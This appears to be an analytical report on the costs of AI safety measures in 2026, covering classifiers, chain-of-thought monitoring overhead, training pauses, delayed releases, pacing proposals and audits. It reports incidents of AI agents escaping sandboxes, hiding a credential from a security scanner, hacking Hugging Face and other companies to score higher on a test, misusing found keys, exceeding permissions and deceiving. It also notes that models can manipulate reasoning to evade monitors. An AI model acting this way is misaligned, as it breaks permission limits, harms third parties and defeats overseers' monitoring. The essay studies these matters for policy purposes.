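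This is evidence against the strict claim that developers never voluntarily adopt a costly measure to prevent harm to other people. The company gained a reputation for caution and avoided breaking or rewriting its policy, but neither benefit depended on the overhead falling to 1%.

A company that adopts a safeguard may not use it everywhere. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers did not run on its human-feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms. Anthropic was already paying to run the classifiers on its customers' traffic, so computing cost seems unlikely to explain the gap.

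As classifiers need less computing power, the handling of flagged requests becomes a larger part of the alignment tax. When the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 detect a request related to hacking, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Fable 5 therefore performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that a "(sometimes comically) broad range of biological questions" also triggered the switch to Opus 4.8.

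Answering a flagged request with a weaker model is usually better for the customer than refusing it, but it also makes it easier for a developer to flag more requests. A biologist who pays for Fable 5 and keeps getting answers from Opus 4.8 loses far more than a 1% overhead would cost. Anthropic kept the biological safeguards anyway, and deployed Claude Fable 5.1 with the same ones.

### The monitorability tax

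Anthropic's classifiers look for dangerous exchanges between a user and a model. Developers also need to know whether a model is misbehaving on its own, for example by cheating on a programming task or exceeding its permissions. One way to find out is to have another AI model read its chain of thought.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as how well a monitor can predict important properties of a model's behavior, such as whether it is being deceptive. In almost every setting OpenAI tested, monitors did substantially better when they could read the chain of thought than when they could see only the model's actions and answers. Models that reasoned for longer were usually easier to monitor.

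This led OpenAI to compare large and small models. It trained a series in which the largest used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the smallest, gave each the same kind of reinforcement learning in mathematics, science and coding, and tested them all at several levels of reasoning effort. A small model that reasoned for a long time could match a large one that reasoned briefly, and its reasoning was easier to monitor. One likely reason is that a larger model does more computation per token, so it can work out more without writing it down.

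The disadvantage is that the small model needs more computing power in total. In an invented example, a large model uses 10 units of computing power per token and solves a problem in 1,000 tokens, for a total of 10,000 units. A small model uses 1 unit per token but needs 15,000 tokens to do equally well, so it uses 50% more computing power. OpenAI calls this kind of extra computing power a "monitorability tax".

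OpenAI also uses the term for a loss of capability. A developer could use the additional 5,000 units to let the large model reason for longer, and would probably get better answers. A developer that switches to the small model instead gives up that improvement in exchange for reasoning that is easier to monitor.

OpenAI does not give a percentage for either version, but it describes the loss of capability as small and the gain in monitorability as much larger. The result is promising but preliminary. OpenAI trained each model only once, so some of the differences between models may be due to chance, and it measured capability on the same kinds of task it had used in training. It also did not count the time users would spend waiting for a small model to finish a long chain of thought.

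There may be cheaper ways to get the same benefit. OpenAI found that asking a model follow-up questions about what it had done made it easier to monitor, mostly because of the new reasoning the model wrote before replying. A developer could ask these questions only when something looked suspicious, so the cost would not apply to every request. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) makes monitorability a goal of training, which could reduce the tax if the training makes the reasoning clearer without making it longer.

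OpenAI has tried to avoid training its models' reasoning directly. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that if developers reward only the results of a model's reasoning, the model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions in the reasoning itself. Any method that trains models to write clearer reasoning has to avoid creating that incentive.

### OpenAI's 20% overhead

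In August 2026, after a security incident and a pause in some of its training, OpenAI expanded its monitoring, which had concentrated on the training runs and internal uses it considered riskiest. The new system covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For the forthcoming Astra, it covers every use that involves tools.

The system resembles Anthropic's final design. Classifiers check the model's activations at every token and pass anything suspicious to a series of increasingly expensive AI investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. If they find a likely violation of an important security boundary, the system alerts staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

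OpenAI estimated the monitoring overhead at "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored", and said that it varied substantially between workloads. This is much less than 20% of all the computing power the company uses, because the monitored portion excludes unmonitored use and the computing power that training runs use to update a model's weights. The Next Web reports that OpenAI did not reveal how much of its total computing power it was monitoring.

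A hypothetical developer that spends $8 billion a year on computing power would pay $1.6 billion a year for monitoring with a 20% overhead. Monitoring only a tenth of that computing would cut the cost to $160 million. The monitoring would then be worth buying if it lowered the yearly chance of a $50 billion accident by more than 0.32 percentage points, instead of 3.2.

An OpenAI spokesperson said that the cost of the monitoring came from internal research and that the company would not pass it on to customers. The cost is therefore closer to a development tax than to the price differences that Leike worried about. OpenAI still has to cover it, and the company does not expect to make a profit until at least 2030.

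Like OpenAI's training pause, the monitoring is a counterexample to the strict claim about cost, but it fits the decision rule because OpenAI benefits from it directly. A model that breaks out of a test environment can damage OpenAI's own systems, and the company may be held responsible for what the model does to other people's systems. Anthropic's classifiers, by contrast, mainly protect the public. OpenAI also needed better monitoring to meet its own conditions for continuing some of its work, so the monitoring was useful to the company even if no accident would have happened without it.

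Cost may still have influenced how much OpenAI monitors. Its requirements apply to models above a certain capability and mostly to work that involves tools, where a mistake could do the most harm. OpenAI presents these limits as a response to risk, but they also reduce costs. It is unclear whether the company will maintain the system if competitors spend less. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety group, said the duration of OpenAI's wider safety effort would depend partly on market pressure.

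### Will monitoring become cheaper?

Anthropic's overhead fell from about 24% to about 1% in a year, but OpenAI's will probably fall by less. OpenAI's system already has a first check that uses the model's activations and takes little compute, which is the change that saved Anthropic the most in its final redesign. Most of OpenAI's remaining overhead comes from the investigators.

If the first check costs almost nothing, the overhead is the share of activity investigated multiplied by the relative cost of investigating it. An overhead of 20% could mean that OpenAI investigates 5% of activity at four times the original computing cost, or 20% of it at the same cost. OpenAI has not said which is closer. Either way, it could save money by reducing false alarms or by using smaller models to investigate.

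OpenAI's investigators, however, have a harder task than Anthropic's classifiers. A classifier for biological weapons looks for a narrow range of content in one exchange. The investigators have to recognize data theft, destructive behavior and attempts to defeat safeguards, sometimes over a long series of actions that each look normal. In its 2025 experiments, OpenAI found that larger monitors generally did better and reasoning models did better when they reasoned for longer. A company that finds a cheaper way to monitor may therefore spend the savings on better detection.

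Monitoring could also become less effective at the same cost. In September 2026, Pachocki wrote that OpenAI's ability to rely on reading its models' reasoning was "progressively diminishing" for three reasons. Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, which OpenAI has to supervise in training. They are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. They can also solve harder problems without writing any reasoning.

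Pachocki based this on internal evaluations and gave no figures in the essay, so it is hard to tell how quickly the method is getting worse. Still, the claim is a notable change from OpenAI's position nine months earlier, when the company had found no material loss of monitorability in two of its largest reinforcement learning runs, although it had warned that much larger runs might cause one.

A developer in this position could accept the monitorability tax by using smaller models that reason for longer, or rely more on activations. Pachocki hopes to train monitors that have direct access to both a model's internal workings and its written reasoning. A simple probe is very cheap to run, but a monitor that can interpret complex behavior from activations may not be.

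Pachocki also expects AI progress to be increasingly limited by how much developers can trust their monitoring. If a company will not train its next model until it trusts its monitoring, an expensive monitor that it can trust could let it finish the model sooner.

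## The cost of delay: held releases, limited access and pauses

A company that holds back its next model until it trusts its safeguards incurs a time tax. It loses sales each day and may lose its lead and some customers to a rival. The model also becomes dated while it waits, and if the date of the next version is fixed, it has less time as the company's best product. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a report on safety tests of the next version, 75 days later, on 17 November. If a model has 75 days before its successor, a two-week delay takes away nearly a fifth of that time.

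### What a day of delay costs

Developers do not usually publish the cost of a delay, but their revenue allows a rough estimate. OpenAI said in March 2026 that it was taking in $2 billion a month, or about $66 million a day. Its revenue has probably grown since then, which would raise the estimates below in proportion.

A delay does not cost the whole $66 million, because customers go on paying for the existing models. The loss is roughly

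d × u × r + s × r × t

where d is the number of days of delay, r is daily revenue, and u is the fraction by which the new model would have raised revenue. The second part covers customers who leave because of the delay: s is their share of revenue, and t is the number of days they stay away. The table gives the first part for two guesses at u.

| Delay | New model adds 10% to revenue | New model adds 30% |
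|---|---|---|
| 1 day | $6.6m | $20m |
| 2 weeks | $92m | $276m |
| 6 weeks | $276m | $828m |

If customers who provide 2% of revenue also leave for a year, the company loses another $480 million. Under the 10% assumption, a two-week delay then costs $572 million, more than four-fifths of which comes from customers who went to a rival when the company lost its lead.

These figures measure revenue, so they overstate the loss in profit, because a company with fewer customers needs less computing power. But they leave out the cost of idle chips and the reaction of investors. In the earlier example of a developer that fears a $50 billion accident, a two-week delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of the accident by at least 0.18 percentage points, or 1.1 points if the 2% of customers leave.

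### Shorter tests and promises to stop

Between 2023 and 2025, developers seem to have tried to shorten delays before release. OpenAI spent about six months testing GPT-4 and making it safer before releasing it in March 2023. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had compressed its tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some people testing OpenAI's newest models had only days to do so. One tester told the newspaper that testers had found some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities only after two months.

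People who spoke to the Financial Times blamed competition for the shorter testing, while OpenAI said that automation had made its tests faster, and both could be right. The comparison also exaggerates the change, because OpenAI spent some of the six months making GPT-4 a better product.

Over the same period, companies promised to stop development if their models became too dangerous. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation organization METR, lists conditions for halting development among the elements such policies share. *Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 proposal, cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that developers should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

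Some of the promises depend partly on what rivals do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during the development of any model with Critical capabilities, even if the company does not plan to release it. But the version published in April 2025 lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

Anthropic went further in weakening its promise. Its 2023 policy committed it to pause training if its safety measures were not ready for the next model, but it replaced this commitment in February 2026. Time reported that under the new policy, Anthropic would delay development if its leaders thought both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that commitments by one company made little sense while competitors raced ahead. This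 is some of the clearest evidence that the competitive disadvantage of acting alone affects what companies are willing to promise.

### Limited releases

A developer can avoid part of the cost of delay by releasing a model to only some customers. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Anthropic gave access only to selected companies and organizations, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools.

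OpenAI chose a different compromise for Astra, selling the model widely but restricting its most advanced hacking abilities, first to a small group of testers and then to members of Daybreak Blue, a program for people who defend computer systems. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might also slow or stop ordinary customers' legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security. In ChatGPT, a user may be able to review the flagged action and continue, but a flagged task sent through the API stops.

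The cost of a limited release depends on who is left out. The developer may lose little if the selected customers are the ones who would have paid most, or if it has too few chips to serve everyone anyway. It may also gain something, because rivals find it harder to copy a model they cannot use. Limited releases are therefore weaker evidence than full delays that companies will give up money for safety.

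### Withdrawals and delays at the government's request

The US government caused some of the delays in 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic restored them on 1 July, 19 days later. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes this episode and another in which OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

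Anthropic's withdrawal was compulsory, so it is not evidence of what developers do by choice. It was probably more disruptive than a delay of the same length, since it took away models that customers were already using. The limits on GPT-5.6 were legally voluntary, but the government showed that summer that it could force a company to withdraw a model, so OpenAI had good reason to treat the request as more than advice.

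### OpenAI's first pauses

The first pause that OpenAI reported in 2026 affected only its own staff. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. In one test, the model was told to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal chat service. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and then posted the results publicly on GitHub. Another time, it split a login credential into two pieces so that a security scanner would not recognize it.

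OpenAI suspended internal use of the model, turned the model's failures into new tests, and added a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions. It then restored limited access. The company temporarily lost a research tool, but it lost no revenue from the model, which was not on sale.

In a much more serious incident in July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the agents did this to score higher on a cybersecurity test and also hacked at least one other company, Modal Labs. On 20 July OpenAI shut down the service that ran code during training, then brought it back with more restrictions.

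In July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, although it described the pause in full only on 18 August. It held its largest planned run for longer and restarted it on 28 August, at most about 39 days after the shutdown. The company wrote that its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller training runs and work on customer products continued.

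Meanwhile, on 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model at this level can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without human help. OpenAI moved work on Astra into more secure environments and stopped any work that did not yet meet the new requirements. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this perhaps the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model's development specifically because of its hacking ability.

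These restrictions followed OpenAI's own framework. OpenAI could have changed it but was not entirely free to ignore it, because California's SB 53 penalizes large developers that violate their published frameworks. The July pause is better evidence of voluntary adoption, because it began before OpenAI had any evidence that Astra might be at the Critical level.

The delay produced a safer model, at least in OpenAI's tests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of harmful hacking requests that used jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another set of tests, the researchers gave models extremely hard hacking tasks and left tempting but off-limits targets nearby. Sol tried to reach them in 56% of tests, and Astra in none.

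OpenAI could also use these improvements to sell the model. The launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls it the world's "most intelligent and aligned model". So some of the money and time spent on the delay went into a feature that OpenAI thought customers would value.

### Where the computing power went

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows that the restrictions on Astra freed computing power, most of which the company used for other models. In the week after 7 August, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the reinforcement learning work it analyzed fell by 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall.

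These figures imply that the total fell by about 2%. If Astra-class models had been using 100 units and lost 59.2 of them, other models gained 85% of that, or 50.3 units. Since that was a rise of 17.2%, the other models must have been using about 293 units before. The total therefore fell from about 393 units to 384.

So OpenAI left hardly any of this computing power idle. It still had less to use on its most advanced model, but an estimate that treated the chips as idle would greatly overstate the loss. The shutdown on 20 July probably set OpenAI back more. Training compute fell sharply as teams adapted to the new restrictions, and most of the compute Astra-class models used between then and 6 August went to testing safety and security improvements.

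The shift also affects how much the restriction improved safety. Moving work from a dangerous model to less capable ones helps if the danger comes from that model, but experiments on the weaker models can produce methods that bring the next powerful model sooner. The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* noted that the computing power went to other uses even inside a company that wanted the restriction to work.

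### Anthropic's response

Anthropic did not follow OpenAI at first. On 14 August it said that its most capable models would not need a pause if the safeguards in its 186-page report were followed. Axios pointed out in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that the disagreement could put the two companies on different release schedules while both were preparing to go public.

A developer that already has adequate safeguards gains nothing from a pause, so Anthropic's position was not necessarily less cautious. But it was also the position that required the company to give up the least. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that by early September Anthropic had paused some training too. Anthropic had disclosed that its models had escaped from test environments, so it may have been reacting to its own problems as well as to OpenAI's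 example.

Anthropic's safety policy has a separate threshold that is met when AI-assisted research doubles the pace of progress in AI capabilities. On 10 November, the company said in its prospectus for potential investors that it had met this threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. In the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, the company said that the model itself had probably not met the threshold.

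A company that acts on a forecast can build safeguards before it needs them, which should make a later delay shorter. It can also announce that it has crossed a threshold without withdrawing a product from sale, so the announcement is not comparable to a pause.

### The second pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI paused training of its latest models again in late September, after agents took actions it had not asked for (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Some agents had found developer keys and used them to collect data from the Department of Education, and others had reposted information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere on the internet. The information was all public, so the harm was much smaller than in July, but OpenAI still stopped training within hours of disclosing the incidents. It said it expected to have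 to pause again.

On 28 September OpenAI announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The Associated Press's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model gave up on tasks less easily than before, which made it more useful, but it also did things nobody had authorized. Reuters reported that The Wall Street Journal also found the model to be more deceptive.

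OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November instead. If GPT-6.1 would otherwise have come out in October, customers waited 17 to 47 extra days for a better model. If the new model would have added 10% to revenue, the delay cost OpenAI between $110 million and $310 million. The true figure could be much lower, because GPT-6.1 was a small update to a model less than a month old.

OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold GPT-6.1 back, because businesses do not want an agent that exceeds its permissions on their computers. It had a similar reason to withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o in 2025, but that version had already been released. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published the day after the GPT-6.2 system card, acknowledges that the company's stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

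### Calls to slow down together

In late July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if it ever becomes necessary. They did not ask for an immediate pause. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they argued that no company or country can slow AI development alone.

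OpenAI endorsed the effort as a company. In a statement reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, it said that AI may at some point advance so fast that the world will need to pace it.

Axios called the companies' situation a prisoner's dilemma. All of them might be better off slowing down together, but each gains by carrying on. A two-week delay would cost a company like OpenAI $572 million if it delayed alone, but $92 million if every developer delayed, because no customers would leave for a faster rival. Some of the $92 million may be sales that are delayed rather than lost.

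State lawmakers wanted the companies to begin without waiting for the federal government. According to the California State Senate, Alex Bores of New York, Daniel Didech of Illinois and Scott Wiener of California called for a Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework, which the companies would negotiate and third parties would verify. In their letter, published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they argue that such coordinated efforts are probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. That goes further than the evidence allows, since OpenAI had already slowed down on its own. But a company can sustain a two-week pause alone much more easily than one with no end date.

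Pachocki hopes that voluntary slowdowns will be common until the industry has shared safety standards. In November 2026 Pachocki proposed "common limits" based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it had reached a particular milestone in its ability to understand and monitor its models.

Pretraining loss measures how badly a raw model predicts text. It is the average of −ln p over a large amount of text, where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. If a model always gives the right token a probability of one in ten, its loss is ln 10, or about 2.3. Researchers often convert this into perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. Here the perplexity is 10, the same as for guessing at random among ten equally likely tokens. Better models have lower loss, so a limit would be a level of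 loss that a developer agrees not to go below.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's loss curve, but described several drawbacks. The main one is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining, so a company could stay within its limit and still make its model much more capable. OpenAI's pauses in July and August were mostly pauses in reinforcement learning, so a limit on loss alone would not have required them.

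Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, adds that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so the levels of their curves are not comparable and a common limit on loss would need a common test. Kaplan wrote that a complete system would have to make up for the limit's drawbacks, and was eager to work on shared measures, although Faisal presents Kaplan's article as a verdict that the limit would not work. Limits on training compute have problems too. Kaplan reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that were the most capable of their time.

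Anthropic also wants companies to disclose how much of their research AI does, how well they oversee AI agents and how they use their computing power. It publishes its own figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* and expects them to change if developers coordinate on pacing, which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has urged them to do. Under that wording, a larger slowdown at Anthropic depends on what other developers do, as it does under the company's revised safety policy.

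Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a limit that accounts for companies' ability to shift computing power between uses. In their example, a company normally uses 66% of its computing power for research that makes AI more capable. Under pacing, it would use 20% for this research and 51% for serving customers. This would slow research but cost the company less than leaving its chips idle, because the chips would still earn money. Companies would have to log all their computing work, and Dean and Larsen concede that basic logs would be too easy to cheat. They estimate that stronger audits could keep the error to about 6%.

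The main political objection to delay is foreign competition. President Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was far ahead of China and intended to stay there. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones as well. Chinese developers would have weaker American models whose answers they could use to train their own (distillation), and less advanced methods to steal. The United States would therefore lose less of its lead by acting alone, but it would probably still lose some, since Chinese companies also make advances of their own.

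### Whether the pauses refute the claim

OpenAI paused training in July and September and shelved a planned release. No law required the July pause, so developers do sometimes slow down without being forced to. These decisions are much weaker evidence about whether developers will accept a very expensive delay. The longest hold on a training run lasted less than six weeks, and OpenAI kept selling its existing models throughout. Under the 10% assumption, a two-week delay costs about 0.4% of yearly revenue if no customers leave.

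The pauses in July and September both followed incidents, and the first was partly self-protection, because the agents had compromised OpenAI's own research infrastructure as well as other companies' systems. GPT-6.1 Astra is a better example of precaution, since OpenAI acted on the results of its own tests. But it did so three days after disclosing the incidents on government websites and a day before AI executives were due to meet Trump.

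Anthropic is the clearest case of another developer following OpenAI's example, and it paused only some of its training. Meta had reported similar escapes but is not known to have paused. If a company could slow down alone without losing much, more developers would probably have done so after a summer of such incidents.

The contrast with 2025 is harder to explain with the cost argument. OpenAI gave some testers only days in 2025, but by 2026 it was willing to stop training for weeks. A lost day cost it more in 2026 because its revenue had grown, and it was still competing with Anthropic and Google. But an accident also seemed more likely, and it seemed that one might cost the company more. A prediction based only on the size of the time tax would have wrongly been that OpenAI would become less willing to delay.

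## The cost of audits, security and safety research

Some safety measures change how the company operates rather than the model itself. Audits give outsiders access to the company, security restricts what its own staff can do, and safety research takes people and chips away from other projects. Most of this burden is development tax, but for audits, money is the smaller part of the burden.

### What an audit costs

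*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit of a leading AI developer as a rigorous outside check of its safety and security claims, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. It recommends that audits cover how the company uses AI internally, protects its information and makes decisions about safety, as well as the models it sells. It describes four levels of assurance and recommends the lowest as a baseline for all leading developers. According to Fortune (2026), that level resembles the limited-access outside tests that companies already use.

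The best available cost figure comes from an investigation rather than a routine audit. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done, four more than planned. They used GPT-5.6 Sol to go through the records of about 1,200 agents, which had exchanged more than 70,000 messages. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that the investigation used about $400,000 of API credits, which OpenAI provided free.

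Three people worked for six days, which comes to $90,000 at a generous $5,000 per person per day. That brings the whole investigation to roughly half a million dollars, not counting preparation and writing. Relying so heavily on AI made the results less trustworthy. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, called it a "slop-vestigation", and the team could not rule out that the model had misled them, since a version of that model took part in the attack. But people could have read the messages for a similar sum. At one minute per message, reading 70,000 messages would take about 146 eight-hour days and cost $730,000 at the same rate.

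When the European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in 2021, it estimated that the Act's requirements would add €6,000–7,000 to the cost of supplying an average "high-risk" system, such as a program for screening job applicants. It assumed that such a system would cost about €170,000. Verification would add another €3,000–7,500. A study for the Commission estimated that a company without a quality management system would spend €193,000–330,000 to set one up and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. These figures are a poor guide to leading developers' costs, because the Commission had ordinary business software in mind and made its proposal more than a year before ChatGPT's release.

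Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes planned spending at the other extreme. Embedded evaluators work inside an AI company, with access comparable to an employee's, and can follow a model through training and talk to staff. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work, an average of at least $200 million a year each. This investment would cover much more than one company's yearly audit.

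The table compares these costs with two levels of yearly revenue. The first is $500 million, the level above which developers are covered by New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The second is $24 billion, which is OpenAI's March 2026 revenue of $2 billion a month multiplied by twelve. The $5 million audit is hypothetical, and its cost is set at ten times that of the Hugging Face investigation.

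| Yearly cost | Share of $500 million | Share of $24 billion |
|---|---|---|
| One investigation like METR's, $0.5 million | 0.1% | 0.002% |
| A much larger audit, $5 million | 1% | 0.02% |
| Embedded evaluation on Anthropic's scale, $200 million | 40% | 0.8% |

Only the cost in the last row would strain the budget of the smallest company the New York law covers. For a company like OpenAI, even a $5 million audit costs less than two hours of revenue. Leading developers could have afforded thorough audits years ago but did not commission them, so money is not the main obstacle.

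### Trade secrets

An auditor needs to see things that a developer wants to hide from its rivals. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) point out in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that even someone who can only send requests to a model may be able to extract some of its training data, train a copy on its answers or work out how to jailbreak it. Access to the model's internal activations reveals more.

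Researchers tested whether a developer could keep some of its secrets by giving auditors something else instead. They simulated the auditor with a small neural network that received information from the model under audit and tried to answer a question about it. They varied how much of the model's internals the auditor could see, how many requests it could make, and how large its network was. Combinations of these resources that produce equally accurate audits are equally useful to an auditor, which gives an exchange rate between the resources. For example, if 100 requests without internal access worked as well as 20 with it, the developer could keep its internals private by allowing 80 more requests.

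How much internal access helped depended on what the auditor was looking for. For estimating how differently a model treats two groups of people, more requests and a larger auditing network helped more than internal access, so a developer could reveal very little secret information. Internal access was decisive when the auditor was checking whether the developer had swapped the model's real answer for its answer to a different input. For detecting lies by four open language models, seeing one layer of activations was crucial, but further layers added little.

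The first two tests used small classifiers that the researchers trained themselves, so the exact rates will not carry over to a leading developer's models. The pattern is still discouraging for companies that hope to pay for extra computing power instead of disclosing more. This substitute works best when the auditor can trust the developer's answers and worst when the auditor is checking whether the developer is cheating.

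Embedded evaluators also pose a problem because they learn about unreleased products and research plans and may later work for a competitor. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) describes two precautions under discussion: having company employees watch the evaluators work, and barring evaluators from working at two AI companies at once. The second would be expensive for evaluators, since there are few companies to evaluate and few people qualified to do it.

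### Control over the findings

In September 2026 Dario Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them editorial independence a few days later. But two people familiar with the private negotiations told Reuters that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies sought this control until at least 5 October, though Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by 8 October.

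Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to review and approve new firms' reports while those firms learn how its models work. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports. It usually removes confidential details, and evaluators can say when it has made large cuts.

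Anthropic had announced the $1 billion investment on 18 September. According to Reuters' sources, it was still seeking strict control over publication more than two weeks later. The company evidently worries more about publishing a few paragraphs of a report than about spending that much on evaluation. Some of those paragraphs may contain real trade secrets, but a person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk.

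Goyal and colleagues report that in the Hugging Face investigation, for example, the investigators could address only seven questions agreed in advance, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI redact any non-public information. OpenAI seems to have redacted sparingly. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) state in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise.

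METR also figured in a staff dispute at OpenAI. On 9 October the company said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust", after an investigation found that they had violated policies on handling sensitive information. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports Korbak's account that the reason the company gave was how Korbak had communicated with METR. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of the job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable and, according to the researchers' letter, had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything.

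OpenAI denied that the dismissals were about "safety concerns or speaking out", but did not say exactly what the three had done. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the company punished cooperation with an evaluator or a serious leak. Either way, the episode shows a drawback of audits that does not appear in any budget. Auditors learn a great deal from talking to staff, and employees who fear for their jobs will say less. The three researchers said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement about safety.

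### Delay and legal exposure

Delaying a release for an audit can cost far more in lost revenue than the auditor charges. Under the earlier assumption that a new model adds 10% to OpenAI's revenue, each day of delay costs $6.6 million. Six days would cost about $40 million, or 100 times the cost of the API credits in the Hugging Face investigation. Three people would need about ten weeks to read all the messages themselves, and delaying a release for that long would cost about $460 million.

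Developers can avoid much of this delay by starting the audit earlier. OpenAI plans to let outside groups test models during training, and Anthropic's embedded evaluators should already know a model well by the time it is ready for sale. But starting earlier means showing outsiders an unfinished product, which makes the problem of trade secrets worse.

An audit also creates a written record. California's SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", but Goyal and colleagues note that the law defines these narrowly, around death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behavior outside an evaluation. The Hugging Face break-in did not qualify. By inviting investigators in, OpenAI helped produce a detailed public account that SB 53 did not require. People harmed by a later incident could cite that account as evidence that the company knew of the danger.

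A government could remove this deterrent with a safe harbor, a promise that audited companies will not be liable. That would make audits cheaper, but it would also reduce what an accident costs the company, and so weaken its reason to fix what the auditor finds. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on one developer's policy proposals, argues that developers must face liability for severe harms, with no blanket safe harbor, if breaching their other obligations is to have consequences.

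### Before and after the requirements

Until the summer of 2026, outside evaluation was mostly optional. A report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes its members' use of outside assessments "where appropriate", and leaves developers to choose when to bring in assessors and how deeply they look. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, asks signatories to have independent evaluators test their riskiest models, with exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for companies that cannot find a qualified evaluator. Signing is voluntary, but the EU AI Act's legal duties also apply to companies that do not sign.

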